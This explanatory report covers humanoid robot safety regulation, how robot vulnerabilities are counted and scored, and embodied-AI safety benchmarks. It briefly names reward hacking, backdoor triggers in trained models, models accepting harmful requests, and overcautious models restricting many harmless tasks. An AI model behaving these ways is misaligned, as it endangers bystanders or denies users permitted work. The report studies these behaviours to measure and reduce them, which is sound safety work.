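China is writing more humanoid standards than anyone else. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator approved six national standards in 2026, including GB/T 48317.2, which covers how humanoids perceive their surroundings. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies must follow only if a law or contract requires it.

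Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a much larger programme, still a draft in August, in which China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover tests, grades of ability, safety governance and ethics. The plan also proposes a unique identifier for every humanoid, which could make recalls and accident investigations easier. Many of the proposed standards concern interfaces and performance, so the total is a poor guide to how much safer the robots will be.

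### European law in December 2026

Three EU laws matter most for a humanoid, and their main duties start at different times.

| Law | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Until 19 January 2027 | Current safety rules for machinery |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Replaces the directive; not postponed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Since 11 September 2026 | Makers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
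| Cyber Resilience Act | From 11 December 2027 | Remaining security duties apply |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 and moved into machinery law |

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, which brings hacking into the ordinary safety assessment. For most machines, the manufacturer can check compliance itself, but an independent body must take part if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A humanoid may therefore avoid that review if its VLA moves boxes and a conventional circuit handles the protective stop. It may need the review if a neural network detects people and triggers the stop. It is debatable whether a network whose weights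 stay fixed after training counts as "self-evolving".

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network. Makers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This duty also applies to robots sold before December 2027, when the Act's remaining rules begin. The duty would probably not have covered UniPwn or UniBLEed, because nobody has reported an attacker using those flaws. Under the remaining rules, makers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Unitree's slow and unclear patching would then become a legal problem for anyone selling its robots in Europe.

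The AI Act changed most in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the act under which only a few articles apply to it directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, robustness, security and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules are the EU rules that deal most directly with poisoned or unrepresentative training data, but the Commission has not yet written the versions for machinery.

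It is also unclear how many humanoids they will cover. The regulation defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people. According to its preamble, AI meant only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A VLA that moves boxes might therefore not meet the first half of the definition but still meet the second, because its failure could hurt someone. The original AI Act adds the condition that the product must need an independent assessment, and many humanoids with a conventional safety layer may not need one.

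EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French body that follows workplace safety policy, notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise these duties without removing them, but that the effect of the duties depends on what the Commission writes. Companies that want to prepare have little guidance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards on high-risk AI and had published only one, on quality management.

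A robot can also fall under the AI Act because of how it is used. Using a police humanoid to identify people by their faces could count as high-risk from December 2027, and a hospital robot that qualifies as a medical device remains subject to the act's product rules, which apply from August 2028.

A new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim compensation for injuries caused by robots that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. This could matter when even the manufacturer can't explain the decision that caused the injury.

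### American workplace and product law

The United States has no federal safety law specifically for humanoids. The Occupational Safety and Health Act gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, also has rules on machine guarding and on cutting off energy during maintenance. To apply the general duty to a falling humanoid, OSHA would have to show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. A published standard helps OSHA show both, so the delay to ISO 25785-1 matters even though following it would be voluntary in the United States.

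The maintenance rules are hard to apply to humanoids. A technician can switch off and lock the power supply of a fixed machine, but a humanoid carries its own battery, and the technician needs to support it with a stand or hoist before switching it off.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission supervises consumer robots after they are sold and can seek a recall. A company must tell the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. An injured person can also sue under state law over a faulty unit, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. A lawsuit can lead to a safer design, though usually years after the injury.

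### Restrictions on Chinese-made robots

The strictest US rule for humanoids is based on where they are made. On 28 July 2026, the telecommunications regulator FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of these robots cannot get the authorisation that radio equipment needs for sale in the United States unless the Pentagon exempts them. The decision was based on a security finding that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to watch Americans.

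The FCC's ban on new foreign-produced advanced robotic devices includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots that meet certain criteria, according to *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, by the law firm Fenwick. The ban names no country. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says observers widely understand China to be the target, but a German or Japanese humanoid needs the same exemption as a Chinese one.

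The FCC's notice blocks new authorisations for listed robots but does not order anyone to switch off a robot they own. CAICT's *United States*, a summary from a Chinese government research institute, describes the restriction more broadly, as a bar on sale and deployment. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that robots already authorised may keep receiving security updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the permission ends then, an American owner of a G1 could be left with a working robot that nobody may patch against a new vulnerability like UniBLEed.

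Congress is considering further limits. The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July would require the Pentagon to start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). Chen reports in the South China Morning Post that Section 163 would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. No final version appears to have been published by early December. A separate bill, described by Senator Cotton's office, would extend a ban on buying and operating such robots to the whole federal government.

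These measures respond to a real weakness, since researchers have taken over Unitree robots and recorded them sending data to outside servers. But the country where a robot is made is a crude guide to its security. The FCC rule would keep out a well-secured foreign humanoid that lacked an exemption, yet it sets no security requirements for an American one, even if every unit has the same key. The rule also doesn't address the risk of a robot falling.

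### Certified component, certified robot, certified workplace

"Certified" can mean very different things. A certificate for a component shows that a part, such as a scanner or safety controller, meets a standard under stated conditions. It does not cover how the robot's designers use the part. If a humanoid carries a large box in front of a certified scanner at its waist, the scanner may fail to detect a person ahead even though it is working perfectly.

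A certificate for the robot covers the whole machine for a defined use, including how its parts work together. Agility is seeking one for Digit 5. Buyers should check which standard and which safety functions a certificate names, because one for electrical safety doesn't cover how the robot behaves near people. The CE mark on European machinery is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU law, usually without independent certification.

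An assessment of the workplace covers the robot together with its task, floor, traffic and staff. An earlier Digit passed this kind of inspection. Moving an unchanged robot to a narrower aisle can bring people within range of a fall. ISO likewise writes separate documents for the robot and its installation.

General-purpose humanoids are hard to assess under this system. An integrator assesses a conventional robot arm for one job, but humanoids are marketed on their ability to learn new jobs quickly, and each job may bring new objects, postures and people. A company could certify the robot for a limited set of tasks and have the safety layer or planner refuse others, but the robot would then lose much of its advertised flexibility.

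### Do humanoids need rules of their own?

People who think the existing rules suffice can cite robots that work behind fences. ISO 12100 applies to any machine, and employers already have to control recognised hazards. If a barrier keeps everyone beyond falling range and the robot stops when the gate opens, a fall damages only boxes and the robot, and it matters little whether a neural network or hand-written code caused it. Rules written too early could also lock in today's designs, for instance by requiring a way of sitting down that a better robot would not need.

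The case for new rules begins with robots that are no longer fenced off from people. BSI argues in its proposal that no existing ISO standard deals with the hazards of actively balancing industrial robots. General rules require manufacturers to consider falling, but do not specify how hard a push the robot must withstand, how quickly it must reach a stable posture or how to measure either. Without a common test, each company chooses its own, and buyers cannot compare the results. If a robot uses machine learning, an update can also change its behaviour after the assessment. Robots in shops also operate near customers who are untrained and have not agreed to work beside a machine.

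The existing rules seem to be enough for fenced work, provided that employers keep the fence closed during repairs and recoveries, when people have to go in. The rules are much weaker for a robot like Digit 5, which relies on detecting people instead of on a barrier. ISO 25785-1 should help there once it is finished, but it will not help in theme parks and shops because it does not cover places open to the public. Those places will depend on the unfinished revision of ISO 13482, on UL 3300 and on whatever evidence the operator thinks to ask for.

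## How robot vulnerabilities are counted and scored

The Cyber Resilience Act will bar makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, so it matters who records a vulnerability and how they judge its severity. Robot makers and their customers mostly rely on two systems from ordinary computing. The CVE list gives each disclosed flaw a number, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10.

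### How a flaw becomes a CVE

Someone who finds a flaw reports it to a CVE numbering authority, an organisation authorised to issue identifiers for certain products. The authority assigns an identifier, writes a short description and publishes the record. Other databases then copy the record and may add a severity score.

The best known of these is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It received AHA!'s record of the UniPwn command injection early on 26 September 2025, six days after Makris and Finisterre published the flaw. At midday AHA! added a note on the models' shared firmware.

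That single CVE covers four models, but three flaws in one version of the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 each have their own CVE, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The number of CVEs is therefore a poor guide to the number of vulnerable products.

The total also depends on who files the records. The GCVE (2020) record of a flaw in the MiR100, a wheeled transport robot, lists Alias Robotics as the numbering authority, but the company's GCVE scorecard shows no new records in the latest 180 days. If an active authority loses interest in robots, the count can fall even if robots have not become safer.

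Some CVE entries are fictitious. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They still reached the NVD, and one entry in the batch had the maximum severity score of 10. A false entry about a robot might stay listed longer, because few people own the robot needed to check it.

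### Working out an 8.8

The CVSS base score combines how an attacker gets access, how difficult the attack is, and what it does to data and software. INCIBE gives the G1 EDU's chatbot flaw, CVE-2026-76639, a score of 8.8 under CVSS 3.x and 8.7 under version 4.0. The ratings below follow from INCIBE's description of the flaw and produce the published 8.8 under version 3.1.

| Question | Rating for this flaw | Value |
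|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | On the robot's local network | 0.62 |
| Does the attack depend on special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidential data can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker put out of action? | High | 0.56 |

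The first four values give the part of the score for access and difficulty:

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The last three give the part for effect:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

The sum is 8.71, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 8.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and those from 9.0 as critical. The designers chose the constants so that scores would match experts' judgements rather than records of actual damage.

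Very different flaws can get the same score. If an attacker could be anywhere on the internet but needed an ordinary account, the values 0.62 and 0.85 would swap and the score would still be 8.8. For a factory with locked doors and a private network, that flaw would be much more worrying than the one in the G1 EDU.

A small difference in score can also overstate the difference in risk. According to GCVE (2026), CVE-2026-27509 allows someone on a Go2's local network to plant a program that runs when the operator presses a particular button on the controller. If its other ratings matched those in the table, the need for that press would lower the score from 8.8 to 8.0. But operators press buttons often, so the attacker may not have to wait long.

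Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) replaced the formula used in earlier versions with 270 groups of ratings that experts ranked by severity. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

### Why the base score says little about injury

None of the seven questions asks about people. Suppose that a humanoid has two flaws, both open to anyone on its local network. One lets an attacker read every file but change nothing. The other lets an attacker crash the balance controller, so that the robot falls. Each has one high effect and no others, so in version 3.1 both get

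2.84 + 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 6.43, rounded up to 6.5

This is only a medium score, although the second flaw could make a 70 kg machine fall on a bystander. An office printer with the same ratings as the G1 EDU would also score 8.8.

A flaw in a less physically dangerous robot can receive a higher published score. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a command injection flaw in the Go2 at 9.4 (critical) under CVSS version 4.0, while the flaw in the G1 EDU humanoid gets 8.7. The Go2 weighs about 15 kg, less than half as much as the G1 EDU.

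CVSS 4.0 has two optional ways to include safety. A supplemental rating records whether an attack could cause more than minor injuries, but it does not change the score. An organisation that uses the robot can change the score by entering "safety" as the effect on the surroundings. For the G1 EDU flaw, this would raise the score from 8.7 into the critical range. It makes sense to let the organisation decide, because the same flaw is more dangerous when the robot is in a shop than when it is fenced off. However, a small shop is unlikely to recalculate the score, and INCIBE's entry shows only base scores.

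Alias Robotics has proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that includes safety in the main score. The score also reflects downstream effects, such as those of a flaw in a software library that many robots share. This system would give the two flaws in the example above different scores, but someone would have to judge the physical consequences of every flaw, often without access to the robot. INCIBE and OffSeq still publish CVSS scores, so a buyer comparing flaws will mostly see scores that don't account for injury.

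### Seven layers, 39 attacks and 35 defences

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but a hospital or factory has to choose a whole robot. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) developed a way to score a whole robot in their review, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They found 530 papers from 2015 to 2025, read 150 in full and kept 89. From these they collected 39 attacks and 35 defences, and assigned each to one of seven layers.

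| Layer | Attacks | Defences | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | Replacing the firmware through a maintenance port |
| Sensing and perception | 5 | 5 | False laser echoes that hide a pedestrian |
| Data processing | 4 | 4 | Delays that make a control loop miss its deadline |
| Middleware | 4 | 4 | Forged messages between the robot's programs |
| Decision-making | 11 | 7 | A hidden trigger in a trained model |
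| Application | 5 | 5 | Remote control without a password |
| Social interface | 5 | 5 | Voice commands that people cannot hear |

The layers help trace how a small fault can lead to a physical failure. In one experiment that Surve and colleagues cite, competing programs delayed the balance loop of the ROBOTIS OP3, a small research humanoid, and the robot fell. CVSS might treat such a delay as a minor loss of availability.

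Few of the 39 attacks have been tried on humanoids. Most of the evidence comes from cars, drones, factory arms and voice assistants, and Surve and colleagues infer that humanoids with similar parts have the same weaknesses. One entry, reward hacking, needs no attacker. For example, a robot trained to stay active near its charging dock might spin on the spot instead of doing housework.

### How Digit got 79.5%

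The scoring method, called RISK-MAP, starts by multiplying each attack's likelihood by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is the attack's weight, ωᵢ, or zero if the attack cannot apply to the robot. A matrix of 39 rows and 35 columns then rates how well each defence could stop each attack. Surve and colleagues multiply that rating by how fully the robot implements the defence, which gives the effective coverage εᵢⱼ. They combine all the defences against attack i as

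κᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ(1 − εᵢⱼ)

where Π means that the terms for all 35 defences are multiplied together. For example, if two defences have coverages of 0.375 and 0.25 and the rest have none, κ is 1 − 0.625 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53. The robot's score is the weighted average over all the attacks:

Score = 100 × Σᵢ ωᵢκᵢ / Σᵢ ωᵢ

| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Reward hacking, interference with timing |
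| Unitree G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Unauthorised access to its software interfaces, changes to running software, attacks on its models |
| Pepper, a social robot from SoftBank | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Replayed messages, flooding with traffic, memory errors |

Digit's score is a weighted average of expert ratings, so it does not mean that the robot would withstand four attacks out of five. An unlikely catastrophe (0.2 × 1.0) counts the same as a near-certain minor disruption (1.0 × 0.2). Good protection against many minor attacks can therefore mask a lack of protection against a severe one.

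The formula also assumes that defences work independently. Five weak defences with a coverage of 0.25 each combine to

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

which is slightly better than one strong defence at 0.75. But if all five run on the same onboard computer, an intruder with root access may be able to switch them off together.

Surve and colleagues tested their ratings by recalculating each score 1,000 times while randomly varying the inputs by up to 25%. The narrow ranges in the table are less reassuring than they look, because independent errors largely cancel out in an average. Averaging 39 equally weighted ratings would shrink such errors by a factor of about six, but it would not remove an error that shifts many ratings in the same direction. The 25% variation is also small compared with the steps in the rating scale, where moving from "minimal" to "partial" implementation doubles the value from 0.25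 to 0.50.

The ratings are likely to share errors because they come from public datasheets, official documentation and an assumed standard deployment, not from tests of the three robots. A maker can truthfully state in a datasheet that its robot encrypts Bluetooth messages without mentioning that every unit has the same key. A maker that describes its defences in more detail may also score higher without having better ones. The 30-point gap between Digit and the G1 EDU could reflect a difference in security, in documentation, or both.

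Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank dissimilar robots, since a simpler robot can score well because it lacks parts that an attacker could exploit. They consider the method most useful for finding weak layers within one robot. That use is more defensible than the "cross-platform benchmarking" they promise in their abstract.

### Frameworks and teardowns

Mayoral-Vilches makes the more basic objection that researchers cannot systematise knowledge that barely exists. He points out that computer security researchers learned from real attacks, such as Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Humanoid security has no comparable record, so researchers are building frameworks without the evidence to test them. He accepts that a layered model provides useful vocabulary, but wants teardowns of real products to validate it.

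The objection applies most strongly to the percentages, because a likelihood score needs a history of attacks, which humanoids lack. It applies less strongly to the list of attacks, which testers can use to decide where to look. In 2025 the review listed unauthorised access to software interfaces as a weakness of the G1 EDU, and the flaw that INCIBE scored in 2026 starts with such an interface, open to anyone on the local network. The prediction was not very specific, though, as the review made the same criticism of Pepper. Teardowns produce firm evidence, but Mayoral-Vilches's covers only one model.

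### The Robotic Hacking Community's database

A new database collects known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened it to the public on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
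| Robot flaw open to a network attack without a login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw that could have serious physical effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Most of the 1,134 records concern drones or AI software, so the 79.1% does not describe robots alone. Of the 237 records outside that 79.1%, only eight involve an attacker who has to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably involve one who can already run programs on the machine.

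Some of the remaining 128 robot flaws may have been fixed without "confirmed evidence of a fix". UniBLEed is a borderline case. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and Laflamme says it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked this himself. A careful database might therefore still list the fix as unconfirmed. Still, the share of robot flaws with a confirmed fix is far below the 90% that the group found for AI software, so robot owners have good reason to ask for proof of a fix.

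The group classed 81 flaws as having possible physical effects based on its own judgement, not on demonstrated attacks or injuries. The figure is still a useful estimate because CVSS base scores leave out physical effects. Other analysts might use different criteria, for instance by counting every flaw that can make a humanoid fall.

The security company VicOne helped to build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the group describes its Robotic Hacking Village as organised by the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory. VicOne also assigns CVE numbers for robots, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It can therefore create records, help to count them and sell protection against the flaws they describe. The figures may still be right, and others can check them because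 the database is open, but the judgements about physical effects deserve an independent review.

### What the counts leave out

A vulnerability record does not show how many robots are exposed, so a tally would count a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums the same as one in a prototype with ten units. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the Shark flaw, which let someone use a certificate from one machine to send commands to others. Over 24 hours, the researcher who found it saw replies of the kind linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one cloud region. Shark fixed the flaw on its servers, and nobody has shown that criminals attacked any of the vacuums.

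A count also doesn't show how often attackers use the flaws. OffSeq marks the critical Go2 flaw it lists as "not known to be exploited", and GCVE labels the Go2's controller-button flaw "poc", meaning a proof of concept exists. For software in general, *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the US database gained more than 45,000 entries in seven months of 2026, but attackers had used only 1.3% of the flaws found with AI. The share for robots could be lower, because there are fewer of them to attack. It could also be underestimated, because an owner may mistake a hacked robot for a faulty one.

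Totals from different databases are hard to compare. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes an earlier collection, built from community contributions, that lists weaknesses as well as vulnerabilities. According to Mayoral-Vilches, researchers had classified more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020, about four times as many as the 255 robot records in the new analysis. The totals evidently differ because the collections have different rules about what to include.

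The hardest number to interpret is a low one. If a robot has F flaws and researchers have found and published a share p of them, the database contains

N = F × p

If researchers have published 10% of one robot's 100 flaws and all of another's ten, both robots have ten entries. Experience suggests that researchers have often published only a small share of a robot's flaws. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company's researchers examined over a dozen robots in 2017 and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. The AI agent that examined three consumer robots in 2026 found 38. Reviews that find nothing may go unpublished, so these results probably exaggerate how many flaws a typical robot has. But they are still a reason not to treat an empty record as a sign of safety unless the maker can name an outside team that has examined the robot and published its methods.

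## Testing whether a robot makes safe decisions

A robot with no known security vulnerabilities can still hand someone a knife blade first. Researchers look for such mistakes with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring a model's answers or movements. The table lists the main kinds of test, from least to most realistic. More realistic tests are slower and more expensive, so they usually cover fewer situations.

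| Kind of test | What the model or robot receives | What researchers score | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured hazards | A request with an image, a video or a written scene | The risk it names and the response it proposes | Whether the robot would act that way, and in time |
| Planning in a simulated home | A household task and a virtual room | The steps of the plan and their order | Force, speed, grip and balance |
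| Closed-loop simulation | Camera images that change with each movement the VLA makes | Success, collisions, contact forces, tilted or displaced objects | Errors in the simulated physics, and most human behaviour |
| Physical trials | A real scene, usually staged | Success and damage, from sensors and video | Rare events, and events too dangerous to stage |
| Supervised use | Real work, with a person ready to step in | Interventions, stops and near misses | What would have happened without the supervisor |

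### Questions about pictured hazards

Google DeepMind has developed a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. Two models that are now old already gave the desired answer to about 90% of the questions about injuries in the first benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented a harder test, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They turned American hospital reports into 319 written scenes and 287 short generated videos. They also paired 164 generated images with the limits of a particular robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked models to point to the objects the robot could safely handle.

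In September 2025, the three leading models identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenes. They did worse on video. The models tested broke the robot's stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment when an injury could be prevented by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.2 m.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest benchmark in the series. It tests a planner that directs a VLA, including whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when unsure. The announcement gives no scores. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planner beat its predecessor and other leading models on two related tests, on following safety instructions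 and noticing people nearby. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because a good result does not certify the whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed scores for 2026 models. It includes 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, set in homes, workplaces and public places. For each task, the model has to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. In the sequences, it can also try to recover from a failure or call a person. A decision counts as correct only if the choice, the explanation of the risk and the next action are all correct.

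| Model | Correct decisions (single image / sequence) | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 0.4% / 1.3% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% / 52.8% | 0.0% / 2.5% | 47.0% / 31.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B, an open model for robots | 19.6% / 9.6% | 24.8% / 83.5% | 26.1% / 1.8% |

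The three large models almost never agreed to a harmful request, and many of their errors were overly cautious. "Restricted" includes adding a needless precaution or question, which may delay the robot by only a few seconds. Other errors could matter more. When GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and correctly identified the risk in sequences that called for precautions, its action or precautions were still inadequate in 27.1% of cases.

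GPT-5.6 Sol could get some of the tasks right from their wording alone. It made the correct decision in 50.3% of the single-image tasks with the image and in 32.3% without it. The scoring is also lenient in that a model needs to name only half of the listed precautions.

A good result on such questions may not carry over to a robot's actions. When Sun and colleagues gave recent models control of robot arms, the models refused far fewer dangerous tasks than they had in text. The two studies used different tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable. But a list of possible answers that includes "refuse" reminds the model that it can refuse, and a robot at work gets no such reminder.

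*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes TouchSafeBench, a test in which a model watches short simulated clips and judges whether a robot is about to hit a person or an object. The clips include harmless near misses, so a model cannot score well by always predicting a collision.

### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of a robot that cooks some food as requested but creates a fire hazard. If the hazard is a burner left on, the possible outcomes include these:

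| What the robot does | Task finished? | Fire hazard avoided? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks the food and turns off the burner | Yes | Yes |
| Cooks the food and leaves the burner on | Yes | No |
| Refuses to cook | No | Yes |
| Fails to find the pan and never lights the burner | No | Yes |

A test that checks only for cooked food would rate the first two robots equally, and one that checks only for fire would rate the last two as highly as the first. Inspecting the kitchen afterwards would miss a robot that held a towel over the flame and then put it away.

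SafeAgentBench, an early benchmark, has 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the agents tested refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), more capable language models planned better but showed hardly more awareness of danger. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The other 300 tasks are still a useful part of the design because a robot that refused everything would fail them.

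IS-Bench uses ordinary requests in which the danger arises during the task. Its 161 household tasks contain 388 risks, and the scoring checks whether the robot deals with each risk at the right point in the plan. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that a guardrail that only stops the robot is little help here, because the request is harmless and the robot has to deal with the danger and still finish the task. *IS-Bench* (2025) reports that even leading models struggled to recognise and reduce the risks consistently in the original tests. Making them reason about safety helped, but lowered the share of tasks they finished.

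A newer benchmark, *SafeRelBench* (2026), tests whether planners notice dangers that depend on where objects are relative to each other. Across 507 tests, seven agents finished tasks considerably more often than they met the safety conditions. Matched tasks without the spatial danger showed that poor general planning was not the only cause of the failures.

In IS-Bench's simulated home, nothing changes unless the robot changes it. A plan that passes may still be unsafe in an occupied home, where a child could run into the kitchen while the robot is carrying a hot pan.

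### Scoring a VLA's movements

A robot with a sensible plan can still move violently. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the movements of 24 VLAs and similar policies in existing simulated tests. Eighteen performed LIBERO's table-top tasks and nine performed kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365; three did both. The benchmark recorded each run in full and checked it against up to eight kinds of limit. For example, contact force could not exceed 200 N, other objects could not move more than 5 mm, and a held object could not tilt more than 15° unless the task required it.

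| Policy and test | Tasks finished | Runs within all limits | Finished runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, table-top | 69.4% | 77.4% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.7, table-top | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25% |
| VLA-Adapter, table-top | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17% |
| π₀, kitchen | 32.4% | 44.1% | 38% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

The last column is the number of unsafe successes divided by the number of successes. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 37.7% of all runs finished the task but broke a limit:

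P(unsafe | finished) = 37.7 / 81.9 ≈ 46%

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 finished the most kitchen tasks of the nine policies but ranked sixth for staying within the limits. A buyer who compared only success rates would miss its lower safety ranking. Fan and colleagues also checked whether any policies scored well on safety because the robot did nothing. Runs that failed without the robot touching anything were rare, so inactivity explains little of the safety scores.

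A robot can break a limit without endangering a person. Every successful run of one drawer task broke a limit under every policy, so the cause may be the task or the limit. The share of runs counted as unsafe also depends heavily on the force limit. Raising it from 200 to 500 N increased the average share of kitchen runs within all limits from 49.1% to 76.8%, while lowering it from 200 to 100 N reduced the share to 26.3%. Even with the 500 N limit, about a quarter of successful kitchen runs broke at least one limit.

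Developers can use these scores to improve a policy. Fan and colleagues trained π₀.₅ to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones that began in the same position. On new starting positions, the share of runs within the limits rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

These simulated kitchens contain no people. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated people and hands in some of its 75 tasks. In one group of tasks, the robot arm must avoid a hand that is holding an object, and in the harder versions the hand moves or takes an unfamiliar posture. The researchers tested eight VLAs on physical safety and two other models on recognising unsafe instructions. Varied training data made the VLAs move more safely, but they still often failed to finish their tasks.

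### Physical trials and supervised use

Physical trials include real friction, real delays and worn parts, but they can break equipment. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites researchers who let a leading AI model steer a robot's gripper directly. The researchers stopped the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

Fan and colleagues ran a small trial with an SO-101 robot arm and used video to check two of their eight kinds of limit. Four of the 26 successful runs (15%) were unsafe. With so few runs, the true share could be from about 6% to 34%, at 95% confidence.

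Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Their announcement doesn't give the number of trials. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the ability of the company's robot models to stop when a person enters the work area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A customer would still need a separate protective stop with a suitable performance level.

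In supervised use, the robot does real work while someone holding a stop control watches. An accident-free month partly reflects the supervisor's skill, so the number of interventions is more informative than the number of accidents. Some interventions will have been unnecessary, so engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator to estimate what the robot would have done next, although the simulator's errors can affect this estimate.

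### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a robot has the same chance p of a dangerous failure in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

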